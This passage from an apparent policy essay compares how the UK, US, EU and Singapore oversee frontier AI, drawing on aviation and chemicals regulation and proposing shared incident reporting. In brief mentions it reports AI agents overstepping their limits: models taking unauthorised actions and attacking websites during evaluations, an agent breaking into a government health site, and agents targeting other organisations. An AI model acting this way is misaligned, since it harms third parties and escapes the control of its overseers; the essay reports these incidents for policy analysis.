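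In the same speech, Narayan promised that the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital affairs would develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government also plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that serious incidents and near misses become known and the serious incidents are reviewed. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticises the plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers.

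Some members of the House of Lords want to go further. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows the changes they had proposed to the bill by late August.

| Proposed by | What the amendment would do |
| --- | --- |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Let the institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and order a company to restrict or suspend one that fails |
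| Baroness Kidron and others | Require the institute's approval before certain AI products become available in Britain |
| Lord Birt and others | Replace the sector regulators for cyber security with one Office for Cyber Resilience |

The powers Lord Clement-Jones proposed would apply only when a system's abilities threatened the networks behind essential services, so a hospital worried about missing allergies would gain little from them. The new office Lord Birt proposes would regulate cyber security, not AI in general. Lord Holmes, who supports the office, had earlier proposed a single AI regulator in a separate bill.

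The government has so far rejected the single-regulator model, according to Mondaq. It has been less definite about whether to give the institute powers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In August 2026 Narayan said that ministers would consider legislation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public.

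In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a middle course. It called for a law to make the testing institute independent and let it share information with sector regulators, but opposed making the testing institute a regulator. It argued that developers cooperate with a technical body they trust, and might stop if it could punish them.

September's events weaken that argument, because a good relationship with developers did not keep them supplying models for testing. British legal powers might not have secured the models either, since the request came from the White House. Parliament can't compel the White House, but it can keep an untested model off the British market, as Baroness Kidron's amendment would. If the amendment had been law and had covered Claude Opus 5.5, British companies would have had to wait until at least mid-October for the model, about three weeks longer than everyone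 else. The threat of losing British customers might have persuaded developers to push harder for access. The wait would also have put British deployers in much the same position as Fable 5's users in June.

A tester with legal powers would also have a conflict of interest. In August the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites. If the institute were also the regulator and one of its own tests went wrong like that, it would have to investigate itself.

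Parliament's supervision of the institute could be better. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### America's small testing centre

The United States divides the work in a similar way, with much less money for testing. CAISI, a part of NIST that the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates models. Federal agencies police AI use in their own fields. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI medical devices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces discrimination law. States enforce their own rules on both AI use and frontier developers, so even the supervision of developers is split among several bodies.

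CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

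Some critics told the Associated Press that officials could now alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right while so much is unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

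This is a good argument against relying on one body. A president can quickly replace the leadership of a small centre, but can't replace Colorado's attorney general. But state offices, including Colorado's, often have very few staff for this work.

Private partners can supply some of the missing staff. CAISSI and the company Scale AI have built a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would add capacity, but the government would still need people able to judge their work.

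| | EU | UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines frontier models | AI Office | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Its power over developers | Can demand information and impose fines | None; access is voluntary | None of its own; testing is voluntary |
| Who supervises most uses | National authorities | Data, finance, medicines and other regulators | Federal agencies and states |
| Budget of the body that examines models | No figure in the Omnibus | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year |

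Singapore puts more of its effort into helping deployers. Its government publishes voluntary frameworks for managing AI and supports free testing software, including a toolkit called AI Verify, while existing regulators handle banks and medical devices. Goh and colleagues at GovTech took the same approach in developing their method for testing whole applications. A hospital or application company can use such tools without waiting for a law or a new agency. But a careless company can ignore them, and they give the government no special access to unreleased foreign models.

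### How aviation does it

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft and separately certifies the airlines that fly it. An airline must show that it can train pilots and maintain aircraft, even if the FAA approved the aircraft's design years ago. When a design fault appears, the FAA can order every American airline flying that model to correct it. One authority therefore applies different rules to makers and users, with different specialists for each. Supporters of a single AI supervisor can cite this as a strong precedent.

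But the Boeing 737 MAX showed that people in one agency may not share what they know. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the US Justice Department, two Boeing pilots misled the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed about how widely the software could act. Other Boeing employees had disclosed this to a different FAA group, which checked whether the aircraft was airworthy. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

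The comparison fails for general-purpose AI in two ways. First, an aircraft has one main job, so the FAA can define what it must do safely, and its approved design stays fixed until the FAA accepts a change. A model, by contrast, has thousands of uses and may change several times a year. Second, there are too many deployers for any agency to certify. The FAA certifies a few thousand airlines and charter operators at most, while any of America's millions of businesses might use AI.

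Aviation is a better guide for a narrow product built on a fixed version of a model, such as software that ranks emergency patients. A regulator could approve the product, check that each hospital was ready to use it, and require a new approval before the maker changed the model.

Aviation also shows one way to avoid having a regulator investigate itself. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, is separate from the FAA. It can't punish anyone, but it can publicly criticise the airline and the FAA.

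### How the EU handles chemicals

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a central agency registers substances, and national inspectors enforce the rules in factories. A company that sells a hazardous substance must give business customers a safety data sheet. For many substances, the sheet includes instructions for each use that the maker has assessed.

A customer with a different use can ask the maker to assess it, or in many cases do the assessment itself. If the maker concludes that the use is too dangerous to health or the environment to support, it must explain why in writing to the customer and the agency. Customers must also tell their supplier about newly discovered hazards, and about any sign that the recommended precautions don't work.

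A similar rule for AI would help if a hospital wanted to rank patients with the notes tool but its maker had ruled out high-risk uses. The hospital could ask the maker to support that use. A maker that found the use too dangerous would have to say why, and the regulator would learn that hospitals wanted to use the tool this way.

The comparison fails because a substance's properties, such as the temperature at which a solvent catches fire, are the same for every customer. A model's error rate can change with one sentence in its instructions, so a developer's data sheet could never fully describe the product that reaches the hospital.

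REACH is also slow. A customer generally has twelve months to comply after receiving a data sheet with the substance's registration number, and an AI developer might replace a model twice in that time.

### Links between separate bodies

Separate regulators need to see the same incident reports. A nurse who notices that a notes tool has left out a patient's allergy shouldn't have to work out whether the tool is legally a medical device before reporting the error. One online form could take every report, and the regulators could decide among themselves who should handle each one.

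Written evidence to the UK Parliament on the cyber bill proposes part of such a system. Regulators would mark any incident that involved machine learning, and the national cyber response team would pass those reports to the AI Security Institute, which would look for patterns and warn other essential services. In February 2026 the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026) under which reports would flag types of AI failure that were new to a sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. An amendment by Baroness Harding would require reports of near misses within 72 hours.

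Baroness Harding's duty would apply to essential services, their critical suppliers and certain digital companies, and it is unclear whether it would cover AI developers. Polo has the same worry about the government's plans, which might require reports only from the victims of AI incidents. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a system that relied on victims' reports would have missed the best chance to prevent it.

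A duty to report also achieves little if the company isn't watching its agents. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, made this point to Infosecurity Magazine, citing an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health site. The break-in took months to come to light.

Model testers also have to pass information to sector regulators. A government witness told a UK Parliament committee that the AI Security Institute often speaks to Ofcom. Regular conversations are useful, but they depend on who holds each job. A legal mandate to share information, as the Tony Blair Institute proposes, would be more reliable, but it would need to protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

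Lending staff would spread scarce skills further than hiring could. The AI Security Institute might send two engineers to the medicines regulator for six months to help it test summarising tools. In return, the regulator could send a clinician who knows which omissions from a summary can kill a patient, to help the institute write a better test for developers' models. The institute would be two engineers short during the exchange, which is a reason to fund it as well as permit it.

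Some cases will still fall outside every regulator's remit. Trajectory Labs was neither a developer nor an ordinary deployer when its agents targeted Epoch AI, and a school that buys a faulty homework tool may find that no regulator covers it. A simple rule would require the first body that receives a report to keep the case until another body accepts it in writing. That first body would also need the power to order a temporary stop, since an agent can do a lot of damage while two regulators discuss whose case it is.
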